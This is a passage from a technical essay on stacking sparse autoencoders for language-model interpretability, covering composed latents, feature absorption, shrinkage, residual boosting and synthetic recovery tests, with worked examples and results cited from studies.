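With nine latents, the reconstruction-trained stage can learn composed latents again. If it uses TopK with $k = 1$, one latent per combination gives exact reconstruction, but one latent per feature does not. With $k = 2$, both are exact, so the loss doesn't favour either. An L1 penalty favours composed latents because a "blue square" latent fires at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while separate "blue" and "square" latents have a total activation of 2.

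The same comparison of $\sqrt{2}$ with 2 appears in the discussion of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a post whose SAEs mostly learned pairs of features. The post used two groups of two features, so there were as many pairs as features, four of each, and width could not favour either. Larger groups of $n$ features give $2n$ features but $n^2$ pairs, so limiting the width discourages memorising pairs.

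A commenter on the same post made the more basic objection that the SAE's training data contain no record of which directions the experimenter chose as features, so an SAE that finds another set of directions for the same data has not necessarily failed. The objection applies to the colours and shapes too, because the nine activations would be identical if "blue square" were a basic property. Anders replied that learning a different set would still be a problem in language models, where recovering the original features from it may not be straightforward. The example shows only that six latents with two active can describe the activations exactly using the features, but not using the combinations.

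The second stage's success also doesn't depend on the first stage. The first stage in this example reconstructs perfectly, so its reconstructions are identical to the original activations. A single six-latent SAE trained on those activations under the same sparsity rule has the same data and loss, and therefore the same solutions. If we compared the nine-latent first stage with the six-latent second stage, we would mistake an effect of width for an effect of stacking. The right comparison is between the second stage and a single SAE with the same width and L0. Any benefit of stacking would have to come from differences between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, such as the removal of noise.

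Evidence from GPT-2 Small is consistent with width playing a role. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations and found that some latents in the larger SAE had directions close to those of several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features, and that this merging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. They call it hedging and trace it to the reconstruction loss rather than the sparsity penalty. Six latents were right for the colours and shapes example because it has six features. In a language model, the number of features is unknown and almost certainly larger than the width of the SAE, so a narrow second stage may replace composed latents with hedged ones.

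### When the codes keep features apart

Codes have the advantage when the first stage has correctly separated two features with similar directions. Suppose the two earlier latents, whose cosine is 0.9, represent different features and never fire together. A second stage with too few latents could cover both with a single latent whose output lies halfway between them. When either first-stage latent fires at strength 1, this leaves a squared error of 0.5 on codes but only 0.05 on reconstructions. A stage trained on reconstructions can therefore merge the features with little error, while training on codes strongly favors keeping them apart.

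Even with enough latents, a second stage trained on reconstructions has to repeat the first encoder's separation of the latents. When only the first latent is active, the code is $(1, 0)$, so the entry for the second latent is zero. The first-stage decoder turns this code into the direction $d_1$, whose projection onto $d_2$ is 0.9. Decoding therefore brings back the interference that the first encoder removed, and the second stage needs what Elhage and colleagues call nonlinear filtering to remove it again.

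When there are more directions than dimensions, two different codes can have the same reconstruction. For the earlier directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the codes $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ both produce the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. The squared distance between the codes is 2, but the distance between their reconstructions is 0. A sparsity rule favours the code with one active latent, even if the input contained the other two features.

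Reconstruction doesn't always discard information. If the first stage reconstructs an input perfectly, running its encoder on $\hat{x}$ returns the original code, because $\hat{x}$ and $x$ are the same vector. The second stage then has all the information and needs only an encoder that can extract it. If the reconstruction is imperfect, two activations with different codes can have nearly identical reconstructions, and the codes may hold a distinction that the second stage can't recover from $\hat{x}$.

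A substantial part of what an SAE learns is how to extract its latents. In SAEs trained on text embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine of only 0.57 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. The two directions differed more for latents that overlapped more with others, which is consistent with the idea that encoder directions must point away from overlapping latents to avoid false activations. A second SAE trained on reconstructions must learn such an encoder again.

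*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a correct decoder direction even though TopK almost never selects the corresponding latent, because other latents usually have larger activations. A second stage trained on reconstructions could therefore score well on MMCS and still have a low F1.

The codes preserve the first stage's mistakes as well as the features it got right. If two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.97 split a single feature, merging them is an improvement. Doing so leaves a squared error of 0.015 on reconstructions but 0.5 on codes, so training the second stage on codes discourages the merge.

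### Co-activation and geometry as evidence

The two kinds of second stage draw on different evidence about which latents belong together. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the first-stage codes, which records how the activations of each pair of latents vary together. The covariance of the reconstructions is

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{x}) = D_1\, C\, D_1^\top.$$

A second autoencoder trained on codes learns from co-activation alone, while one trained on reconstructions learns from a mixture of co-activation and the geometry of the decoder directions. Large variation along one direction in activation space may come from a single latent that fires often, or from several latents with overlapping decoder directions that fire on different inputs, and these two cases are clearly different in the codes.

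Suppose two first-stage latents with perpendicular directions each fire on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they fire together on 1% of inputs, but if they belong to a common pattern, they may fire together on nearly 10%. A second stage with a low L0 can represent the pair with one active latent instead of two. This works on both codes and reconstructions, but on reconstructions, every other first-stage latent whose direction overlaps with the pair makes the pattern less clear.

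The phi coefficient, the correlation between two on/off variables, is one way to measure co-activation. It is $-0.125$ for all 36 pairs of the nine colour and shape latents, so all the evidence for the six features is in the geometry, where the 18 pairs that share a colour or shape have a cosine of 0.5 and the other 18 have a cosine of 0.

Real SAEs are less extreme. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped latents once by how often they fired in the same stretches of text and once by their decoder directions. The two groupings were related, and of the co-activation measures tested, the phi coefficient gave the closest match. The comparison covers large groups of latents, so it doesn't show that co-activation could replace geometry for a particular pair such as "blue square" and "blue circle".

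Leask and colleagues report a closer relationship between decoder similarity and activation similarity for individual latents. They compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine predicted the similarity of the latents' activations with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. But each pair had one latent from each SAE, so the two latents never competed to represent the same input. Within one SAE, a sparsity rule discourages similar latents from firing together, so latents with similar decoder directions may have low co-activation.

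Strong co-activation can also cause a second stage to merge latents that should stay separate. In synthetic tests of its own SAE training algorithm, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found clear feature recovery only when the co-occurrence of features stayed below a critical threshold. In a second stage trained on codes, the first-stage latents play the role of those features. If the result carries over, the second stage will merge latents that fire together very often into one latent, whether they form a meaningful pattern or merely appear in the same texts.

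### An absorbed parent feature

Absorption is a harder test for both designs. Let $f_1$ be a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $f_2$ a child feature that implies it, such as "short". The two are perpendicular and have strength 1. As in the toy data of Chanin and colleagues, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so the parent appears without the child on 20%.

Their proof that absorption lowers the loss uses a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent has the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_1$. The child latent has the encoder direction $f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, so the output is

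$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the average total activation, $0.05\,(2 - \delta) + 0.20$, falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the child latent's activation rises to 1.41 at full absorption, and the total still falls, but only to 0.27.

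A first stage with full absorption and decoder directions of length one gives the second stage these data:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | $(0, 0)$ | $0$ |
| Parent only | 20% | $(1, 0)$ | $f_1$ |
| Parent and child | 5% | $(0, 1.41)$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |

In the codes, the two latents never fire together. Two unrelated latents that happened to exclude each other would produce the same codes, so the codes don't show that the parent is present on the last row. A second stage trained on the codes does not recover the parent with either one or two latents. With two, it copies the codes exactly, and its "parent" latent still misses a fifth of the parent's occurrences, for an F1 of 0.89. With one latent and no bias, the best it can do is copy the first-stage parent latent, because ignoring that latent would add 0.20 to the loss, while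 ignoring the child latent adds 0.10.

The reconstructions contain the parent direction whenever the parent is present. They are identical to the original activations, so training a second stage with two latents favors absorption as much as training the first stage did. TopK with $k = 1$ makes absorption the only exact solution, while $k = 2$ also allows an exact solution without absorption. Removing the L1 penalty therefore does not by itself prevent absorption, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on a larger toy data set.

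A second stage with a single latent, trained on reconstructions, does recover the parent. Without a bias or a sparsity penalty, the direction with the lowest error has a cosine of 0.97 with the parent and 0.23 with the child. The latent fires on exactly the inputs that contain the parent, so its F1 is 1, but hedging tilts its direction slightly towards the child. As with the colours and shapes, a single SAE with one latent trained on the original activations would find the same direction, so the improvement comes from using only one latent.

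Absorption is often incomplete, which leaves some evidence of the parent feature in the codes. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent fired at 0.22 alongside a child latent at 1.27 if both features had strength 1, but it stopped firing when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A second stage trained on the codes could in principle use this weak co-activation, but the sparsity rule favors discarding it. The 0.22 entry makes up only 3% of the code's squared length, so the second stage could complete the absorption with one latent that copies the child and drops the parent, which would save an active latent and add little error.

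Absorption also moves the evidence of a parent-child link from the codes to the decoder directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds on earlier findings that networks tend to represent parent and child concepts in perpendicular directions. Without absorption, the two latents' decoder directions would therefore not overlap, and the link would appear only in the codes, where the child never fires without the parent. After full absorption, the latents never fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. If several children absorb the same parent, their directions also overlap, with a cosine of 0.5 for perpendicular child concepts of equal strength. A meta-SAE uses this overlap directly because it is trained on decoder directions.

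In the Gemma 2 2B example, the overlap was much weaker. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise words that start with S and compared its direction with those of the latents. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for the main "starts with S" latent. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. After they removed that component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The reconstruction of "short" therefore keeps roughly the usual amount of "starts with S", while the code has a zero for the latent meant to detect it. A second stage trained on reconstructions could recover this feature, although a cosine of 0.12 is harder to tell from ordinary interference than the 0.71 in the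 toy example.

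## What the first stage loses and whether a second can restore it

A second stage cannot recover a feature that the first stage dropped, because its only input is the first stage's codes or reconstructions. It may still be able to combine a feature that the first stage spread over several latents into a single latent.

### The information limit

Let $a$ be the list of feature strengths on one input. The network computes $x$ from $a$, the first stage computes $z$ from $x$ and $\hat{x}$ from $z$, and a reconstruction-trained second stage computes its own code $v$ from $\hat{x}$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, it can't grow along such a chain, because each step sees only the result of the step before:

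$$I(a; v) \le I(a; \hat{x}) \le I(a; z) \le I(a; x).$$

If no latent in the first stage responds to a feature, the first stage assigns the same code whether the feature is present or absent, and no later computation on that code can tell the two cases apart. Training the second stage to reconstruct the original activation does not remove this limit. If the feature is present at strength 1 on half the inputs that share a code, the second stage can learn this proportion, but its best output is always 0.5 along the feature's direction, which is wrong by 0.5 on every input.

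The inequality limits information, but recovery scores such as F1 can still rise from one stage to the next. In the colours and shapes example, the nine composed latents together determine the colour of every input, but no single latent does. A third of inputs are blue, so learning whether an input is blue provides 0.92 bits. The "blue square" latent alone provides 0.20 of those bits, and no other single latent provides more. A second stage with a "blue" latent provides all 0.92 bits in one latent, without adding any information to the code as a whole.

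*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure that counts only the information a limited set of prediction methods can extract. An encrypted message, for instance, contains its full content but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Computation can increase usable information, which the paper describes as invalidating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to data sets, explains that transforming the data only makes existing information easier to use, so the increase does not violate the inequality. The second description is clearer for SAEs because mutual information still obeys the inequality, and usable information is a different quantity.

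The second stage helps only when we want one latent per feature, because a classifier that sums the three "blue" combinations already recovers all 0.92 bits.

A second stage may also fail to recover information that the codes preserve. In the earlier absorption example, the codes identify the parent feature perfectly, but the loss of a second stage trained on them doesn't reward a latent that fires on both of the parent's codes.

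### Shrinkage in two stages

An L1 penalty weakens every feature it acts on and removes the weakest ones completely. In the earlier worked example, it lowered the activation of a single active latent by $\lambda/2$. Activations can't be negative, so a latent with exactly the direction of a feature of strength $a$ gets the activation

$$f = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0).$$

A second stage that copies this latent under the same penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ again. This happens with codes and with reconstructions, since the activation is also the length of the vector that the latent adds. For $\lambda = 0.2$, the strengths are:

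| True strength | After first stage | After second stage | After adding 0.2 to active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each stage subtracts a fixed amount, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. Multiplying the final activations by 1.25 restores the feature of strength 1 but brings the feature of strength 0.5 only to 0.375. Adding back a constant restores both if the directions of the active latents are orthogonal. If the directions of two active latents have cosine similarity $c$, each latent loses $\lambda/(2(1+c))$ per stage. This loss is 0.053 when $c = 0.9$ and 0.2 when $c = -0.5$, so the constant to add back depends on which latents are active together.

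Rescaling cannot restore a feature once its activation is zero. The first stage removes the feature of strength 0.08, so the second stage receives the same data as if that feature had been absent. The feature of strength 0.15 survives the first stage at 0.05, but the second penalty removes it. Adding 0.1 to the active first-stage latents before training the second stage would preserve this feature, although the second stage would still shrink it to 0.05.

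Rescaling the codes also changes how much the second penalty removes. If we divide a latent by a scale $s$ before training, the penalty subtracts $s\lambda/2$ in the original units. In the earlier example, a latent that fires on 20% of inputs at strength 2 has a root-mean-square scale of 0.89, and one that fires on 0.1% of inputs at strength 5 has a scale of 0.16. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they lose 0.089 and 0.016. Normalising by this scale therefore reduces the shrinkage of rare latents in the second stage.

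TopK changes which features disappear, because it keeps the $k$ largest activations without shrinking them and sets the rest to zero. A feature of strength 1 can pass through both stages unchanged, and so can one of strength 0.15 if it is among the $k$ largest. Any feature outside the $k$ largest is lost, however strong it is. If the first stage keeps 50 latents and the second keeps 10, the weaker first-stage latents survive only where a second-stage latent represents them as part of a group.

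Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared these rules on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. With an L1 penalty, activations lost up to about 25% of their magnitude at an L0 of about 22. If a second stage removed the same share, about 56% of the original magnitude would remain. At an L0 of 128, TopK scored 0.954 on their shrinkage measure, where higher is better, but 12% of its latents were dead. Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, but none of the SAEs in this comparison did, so 12% may be higher than is usual for TopK.

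Chaudhry and colleagues' own method lowers the L1 penalty for latents with a large average activation and adds a small penalty on squared activations to make the codes more stable. At the same L0, it reduced dead latents to 3.1%. They say the reweighting eliminates shrinkage, but the complete method scored only 0.876, below TopK, and explained 85% of the variance against TopK's 90%. The penalty on squared activations is a likely reason, since it also favours smaller activations.

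### Repairing suppressed features

Shrinkage, also called "feature suppression", can be partly repaired after training. In one set of SAEs with an L1 penalty and 2,048 latents, trained on the six layers of Pythia-70M, reconstructions had 84–89% of the length of the original activations at five layers and nearly the full length at the remaining one.

Shrinkage accounts for only part of the reconstruction's missing length. If the residual is perpendicular to the reconstruction and contains 20% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction has $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 89\%$ of the activation's length even without a penalty. A better test for shrinkage is whether the error falls when the feature activations are allowed to increase.

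The repair inserts a scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder. It trains these factors without the L1 penalty and keeps the encoder frozen, so the same latents still fire on the same inputs. This lowered the squared error by 6% and removed 16% of the damage to the language model's predictions, measured by the rise in perplexity when reconstructions replace the original activations. Training the decoder as well increased these gains to 9% and 24%, and the reconstructions then had 92–100% of the original length. Most of the squared error remained, so the size of the activations was not its main cause. Training the encoder too made far more latents fire, which defeated the SAE's purpose of representing each activation with few latents.

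Weaker latents needed larger scaling factors, as the single-feature formula predicts, but so did frequently active latents, which the formula doesn't explain. Another possible cause of suppression is noise in the encoder's readings, since regression on a noisy input gives a coefficient that is too small. Changing only the decoder cannot remove that noise.

In a two-stage system, the repair should be made before the second stage's training data are saved. A separate factor for each latent is easy to apply to the code, but decoding adds all the contributions together, so a factor applied to $\hat{x}$ scales them all equally. If the second stage trains on codes and already divides each latent by its typical size, constant scaling factors cancel out, but they matter again when the output is converted back to activation space.

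### How errors add up

Let $q = \hat{x} - \tilde{x}$ be the second-stage error and $r$ the first-stage residual. The total squared error is $\|r\|_2^2 + \|q\|_2^2 + 2\,r \cdot q$.

Suppose each stage leaves 20% of the variance of its input unexplained. If the first-stage residual $r$ is uncorrelated with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, then $\hat{x}$ has 80% of the original variance, and the second stage loses a fifth of that, or 16% of the original. If $r$ is also uncorrelated with the second-stage error $q$, the total loss is $20\% + 16\% = 36\%$. A third stage of the same quality would raise it to about 49%.

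If the errors $r$ and $q$ have correlation $\rho$, the unexplained share is about $36\% + 36\%\cdot\rho$, which gives 54% for $\rho = 0.5$ and 18% for $\rho = -0.5$.

Shrinkage makes the two stages' errors positively correlated. In the table above, each stage reduces the feature of strength 1 by 0.1. Each stage's squared error is 0.01, but the combined error is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, twice the sum of the separate squared errors. For the correlation to be negative, the second stage would have to undo some of the first stage's error, for example by raising 0.9 back to 1. Training on codes or reconstructions penalises this because the target is 0.9. Training rewards the correction only if the second stage's target is the original activation.

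The explained variance of a second stage should therefore be measured against the original activations, by comparing the decoded output $\tilde{x}$ directly with $x$. A second stage that explains 80% of the variance of $\hat{x}$ looks as good as the first stage, but under the assumptions above it explains only 64% of the variance of $x$. Percentages measured on codes are even less informative. In the colours and shapes example, six feature latents missed half the variance of the codes but none of the variance of the reconstructions.

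A larger total error does not always mean worse recovery of the features. If the 20% that the first stage drops is noise, losing it does no harm, and the second stage may even find them more easily. Nobody knows how much of the first stage's error on a language model is noise.

### Shrinking and vanishing without a penalty

Removing the L1 penalty does not guarantee correct activations, since interference can also make features shrink or vanish. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed an SAE with no penalty or biases, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. They assume that features are independent and that the directions of features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They argue that the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction loss under these assumptions.

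An SAE with the true feature directions can still give the wrong feature strengths. In the paper's first example, one feature has a dimension to itself and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The true strengths are $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$. The opposed features largely cancel, so the activation is $(0.5,\ 1.0 - 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2)$, and the SAE returns the code $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The second feature's strength falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and the third's falls from 0.8 to 0.

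This information is lost when the network adds the features together, before the SAE is applied. The SAE reconstructs the activation exactly, but strengths of $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$ would have produced the same activation, so no method that uses only the activation, including a second stage, can recover the original strengths.

The second example has three features at 120° to one another in a plane, with directions $(0, 1)$, $(0.87, -0.5)$ and $(-0.87, -0.5)$. The strengths $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ give the activation $(0.17, 0.3)$. Each latent reads its own feature minus half of each of the other two:

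$$0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3, \qquad 0.5 - 0.5 = 0, \qquad 0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3.$$

After the ReLU, the code is $(0.3, 0, 0)$. The network has lost some information before the SAE is applied. The three directions add up to zero, so lowering all three strengths by 0.3 doesn't change the activation, and no encoder can distinguish $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ from $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$. The SAE then loses more. A better encoder could have found $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, which reconstructs the activation exactly, but the SAE's reconstruction is $(0, 0.3)$, which misses a quarter of the activation's squared length. A second stage trained on either the code or the reconstruction would receive the same input as if the first feature were active alone at strength 0.3.

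Cui and colleagues also show that the problem disappears when features are so rare that at most one is present at a time. If only one feature is present and no two directions have a positive overlap, the input to every other latent's ReLU is zero or negative, so those latents output zero and the code is exact. When features are rare but can still occur together, the damage depends on how often overlapping ones do. If each of the three features in the plane fires independently on 1% of inputs, another one is present on only about 2% of the inputs where a given feature fires.

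The theory applies to fewer cases than its conclusions suggest. A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $2n$ directions with no positive overlaps, while SAEs for language models often have 32 times as many latents as dimensions. The claim that the true directions minimise the loss also fails in the second example once the SAE has a fourth latent. Four latents, one in each direction along the two axes, reconstruct every activation exactly, whereas the true directions leave an error. The proof shows only that the error averages to zero, which does not establish a minimum. The two examples therefore show what happens to an SAE that has found the true directions, but training without a sparsity rule may not find them.

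In a test on synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the average number of features that activated the same latent fell as the features became rarer. This agrees with the theory's main prediction, although the test used more features than the theory's assumptions allow.

The analysis also includes a formula for the gap between the loss an SAE minimises and the loss we would like it to minimise. Let $e$ now be the error in the strengths of the true features, and $F$ the matrix whose columns are their directions. For an SAE with the true directions, the two losses differ on each input by

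$$\|F e\|_2^2 - \|e\|_2^2 = e^\top (F^\top F - I)\, e.$$

This is the overlap matrix from the comparison of codes and reconstructions, with true features in place of first-stage latents. Training on codes removes only the overlap terms between first-stage latents. If those latents are composed or have the wrong strengths, the second stage learns to reproduce the wrong quantities more accurately.

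As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the reconstruction loss to activation dimensions that many features share. The true feature directions are unknown, so the weights come from a proxy, such as the variance of each dimension. On synthetic data with features that were not very sparse, weighting brought the feature activations closer to the true strengths at a similar reconstruction error. Weighting cannot help in the first example, where different feature strengths produce the same model activation.

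They also tested the weighting on TopK SAEs for the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to predict when the latent would fire. Average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.8% and improved at every layer. The weighting made the latents easier to describe, but a composed latent such as "blue square" is also easy to describe, so the result is only indirect evidence of better recovery.

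### Training on the residual

An SAE trained on the residual avoids the information limit because its input is what the first stage failed to reconstruct. The reconstruction and the residual sum to the original activation, $x = \hat{x} + r$, so together they preserve all of its information.

In the example with three features in a plane, the residual is $(0.17, 0)$. The reading along the second feature's direction is 0.15 on this residual, up from 0 on the original activation. Adding it to the first code gives $(0.3, 0.15, 0)$ and cuts the share of the squared length that the code misses from 25% to 6%. Applying the same encoder to each new residual brings the total closer to $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, the best available answer. *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses a method of this kind, with the same set of directions in every pass.

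Gadgil and colleagues instead train a new SAE for each pass, a procedure they call boosting:

1. Train the first SAE on the activations and freeze it.
2. Subtract its reconstructions from the activations.
3. Train the next SAE on the residuals, with the same width and sparsity settings.
4. Subtract that SAE's output as well, and repeat.
5. Add all the outputs to obtain the final reconstruction.

They prove that the result is equivalent to one large dictionary. With two SAEs, the sum of the outputs is

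$$D_1 z_1 + b_1 + D_2 z_2 + b_2 = [\,D_1 \;\; D_2\,]\begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{bmatrix} + (b_1 + b_2).$$

Boosting puts the decoder directions of both SAEs in one dictionary, whereas a second stage trained on the first's codes multiplies its decoder matrix by the first's. Boosting therefore adds new latents but does not combine or reorganise existing ones. A composed "blue square" latent in the first SAE stays unchanged. If it already reconstructs blue squares perfectly, they leave no residual from which the second SAE could learn "blue".

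Whether a second SAE can recover a feature depends on why the first one missed it. A feature may appear in the residual at full strength if the first SAE had no latent for it, or if it narrowly missed a TopK cut. A feature suppressed by an L1 penalty leaves at most $\lambda/2$ in the residual, and a second SAE with the same penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each activation. The residuals in the table above, 0.1 for the three stronger features and 0.08 for the weakest, therefore all become zero. Recovering them would require a smaller $\lambda$ or scaling up the residuals before training.

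Overlap can also distort the directions the second SAE learns. Suppose the first SAE has a latent for $(1, 0)$ but none for a feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. When only the missing feature is present, at strength 1, the existing latent fires at 0.6 and leaves a residual of $(0, 0.8)$. The second SAE then learns the direction $(0, 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one. The two outputs sum exactly to the input, but the feature is split between two latents, one of which also fires for another feature.

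Gadgil and colleagues tested boosting on three language models with eight SAEs each. They compared the result with a single SAE that had the same total number of latents and a similar L0. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its closest match in other training runs.

| | One base SAE | One SAE, eight times as wide | Eight boosted SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
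| Explained variance, GELU-1L | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Explained variance, Pythia-160M | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.995 |
| Stability, GELU-1L | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.707 |
| Stability, Pythia-160M | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.680 |
| Stability, Gemma 2 2B | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.583 |

The comparison with the wide SAE is more informative than the one with the base SAE, because the boosted system has more latents and a higher L0 than the base SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, boosting reduced the unexplained variance from 5.2% to 0.5%, so the gain does not come from width alone. The boosted directions were also much more consistent between training runs, but this doesn't show that they match the model's features, since every run could make the same mistake.

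The later SAEs seemed to learn narrower properties. On Pythia-160M, one latent in the first SAE responded to programming concepts in general, while one in the last responded to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". These are single examples, but they fit the idea that the first SAE covers the content with the most variance and leaves rarer details in the residual.

Better reconstruction brought smaller and less consistent gains on other tests. Using only the best latent for each property, boosted SAEs on Pythia-70M identified the topic of news articles with 75.9% accuracy, against 74.6% for the wide SAE, but identified the language of parliamentary documents less accurately (92.0% against 94.2%). On Gemma 2 2B, the measured absorption rate was 0.6% for the base SAE, 0.23% for the wide one and 0.20% for the boosted system. The difference between the wide SAE and the boosted system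 was well within the uncertainty, so there is no evidence that training on residuals reduces absorption more than extra width does.

Boosting is also slow because it trains the SAEs one after another. On one H100 GPU, boosting took about 125 hours for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 60 hours for the wide SAE and 11 for the base SAE.

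## Two-stage recovery in synthetic data

In synthetic data, an experimenter can check every latent against the features that generated the inputs, so a second stage's gains and losses would be easy to count. But no published experiment with known features appears to have trained a second SAE on the codes or reconstructions of a first. The case for using either as input therefore rests on derivations and on tests of single SAEs, which show what a second stage would have to work with.

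### Composed pairs in small toy models

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reported an early test of recovery in 2022. A single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the known features of a toy data set of neural activations. Korznikov and colleagues point out that such tests typically used only about twice as many latents as dimensions, while SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 times as many.

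An SAE can fail to recover the individual features even in a very small problem. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, SAEs trained on data with just two groups of two features mostly learned pairs of features.

A second stage would start from four latents that each represent a pair of features. If every feature always has strength 1, this is the same situation as in the colours and shapes example. The codes don't show which pairs share a feature, and training on the reconstructions with an L1 penalty again favours latents for pairs over latents for single features.

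More is lost if the strengths vary. Suppose the two active features have independent strengths $a$ and $b$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first stage uses one pair latent per input. It reconstructs both features at strength $(a+b)/2$. The squared error is $(a-b)^2/2$, which averages $1/12$, or 12.5% of the average squared length of the input. A second stage trained on the reconstructions could still find the individual directions but could not restore their strengths, because neither the code nor the reconstruction contains the difference between $a$ and $b$.

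### High explained variance from unrelated directions

Korznikov and colleagues set a much harder problem. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions, with strengths near 1 and about 20 features active per input. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has a learned threshold below which it outputs zero. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct its input from each of several nested subsets of its latents, which encourages general features to appear in the smallest subset.

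When all features were equally common, TopK recovered them almost perfectly, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka failed, each explaining about 67% of the variance. In data with a long tail of rare features, where firing rates ranged from 0.0003% to 6% of inputs, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%.

A rough calculation shows why an explained variance of 67% is such weak evidence of recovery here. Suppose an SAE selects the $k$ decoder directions closest to the input, and that these directions have little in common apart from their overlap with it. If $\rho$ is their average squared cosine with the input, the best reconstruction that weights each direction by its overlap explains

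$$\text{EV} \approx \frac{k\rho}{k\rho + 1 - \rho}.$$

With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to any input have $\rho \approx 0.080$, which gives an explained variance of 0.64. These directions need not be related to the features. With the true feature directions, $\rho$ rises to about 0.098 and the explained variance to only 0.69.

The formula also works reasonably well on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 random decoder directions kept fixed during training. At its L0 of 160, the formula predicts an explained variance of 0.41, and they measured 0.43.

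The TopK success is also less complete than it looks, because the recovery score measures only directions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 20 active features shift each encoder reading by nearly 0.5. This interference lifts the readings for some of the 3,180 inactive features above those for active ones. If the encoder uses the true directions, only about 7 of the 20 latents it selects correspond to active features, which gives an F1 of about 0.35 despite an MMCS close to 1. Training can't improve a linear encoder much beyond this, because 3,200 random directions cover the space almost evenly.

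A second stage could therefore inherit either of two problems:

- **Wrong directions, from BatchTopK.** A second stage trained on the codes can copy the wrong latents, and nothing in its loss discourages this. The reconstructions still contain two thirds of the variance, so a TopK second stage might find the features in them, as TopK does in the original activations. The missing third makes this uncertain. Even if it worked, the gain might come from switching to TopK rather than from adding a stage.
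- **Right directions with wrong firings, from TopK.** A second stage trained on the codes learns to reproduce the false firings. One trained on the reconstructions has to read 3,200 overlapping directions from 100 numbers again, with the same interference. Neither is likely to improve the F1.

A third problem, in the data with unequal firing rates, is that squared error puts little weight on rare features. A feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to its firing rate, so the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of the variance. The SAEs that recovered only these features explained 71% of the variance, and the difference must come from latents that match no feature. The reconstructions therefore retain some information about the rare features, but training a second stage with the same squared error puts as little weight on them as training the first did. Rescaling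 the codes to give rare latents more weight doesn't help either if no latent represents the rare feature.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They also think the advantage is an artefact of the simple data. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with random, frozen parts scored nearly as well as fully trained TopK SAEs, and the same was true of the other SAE types.

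### Correlated and hierarchical features

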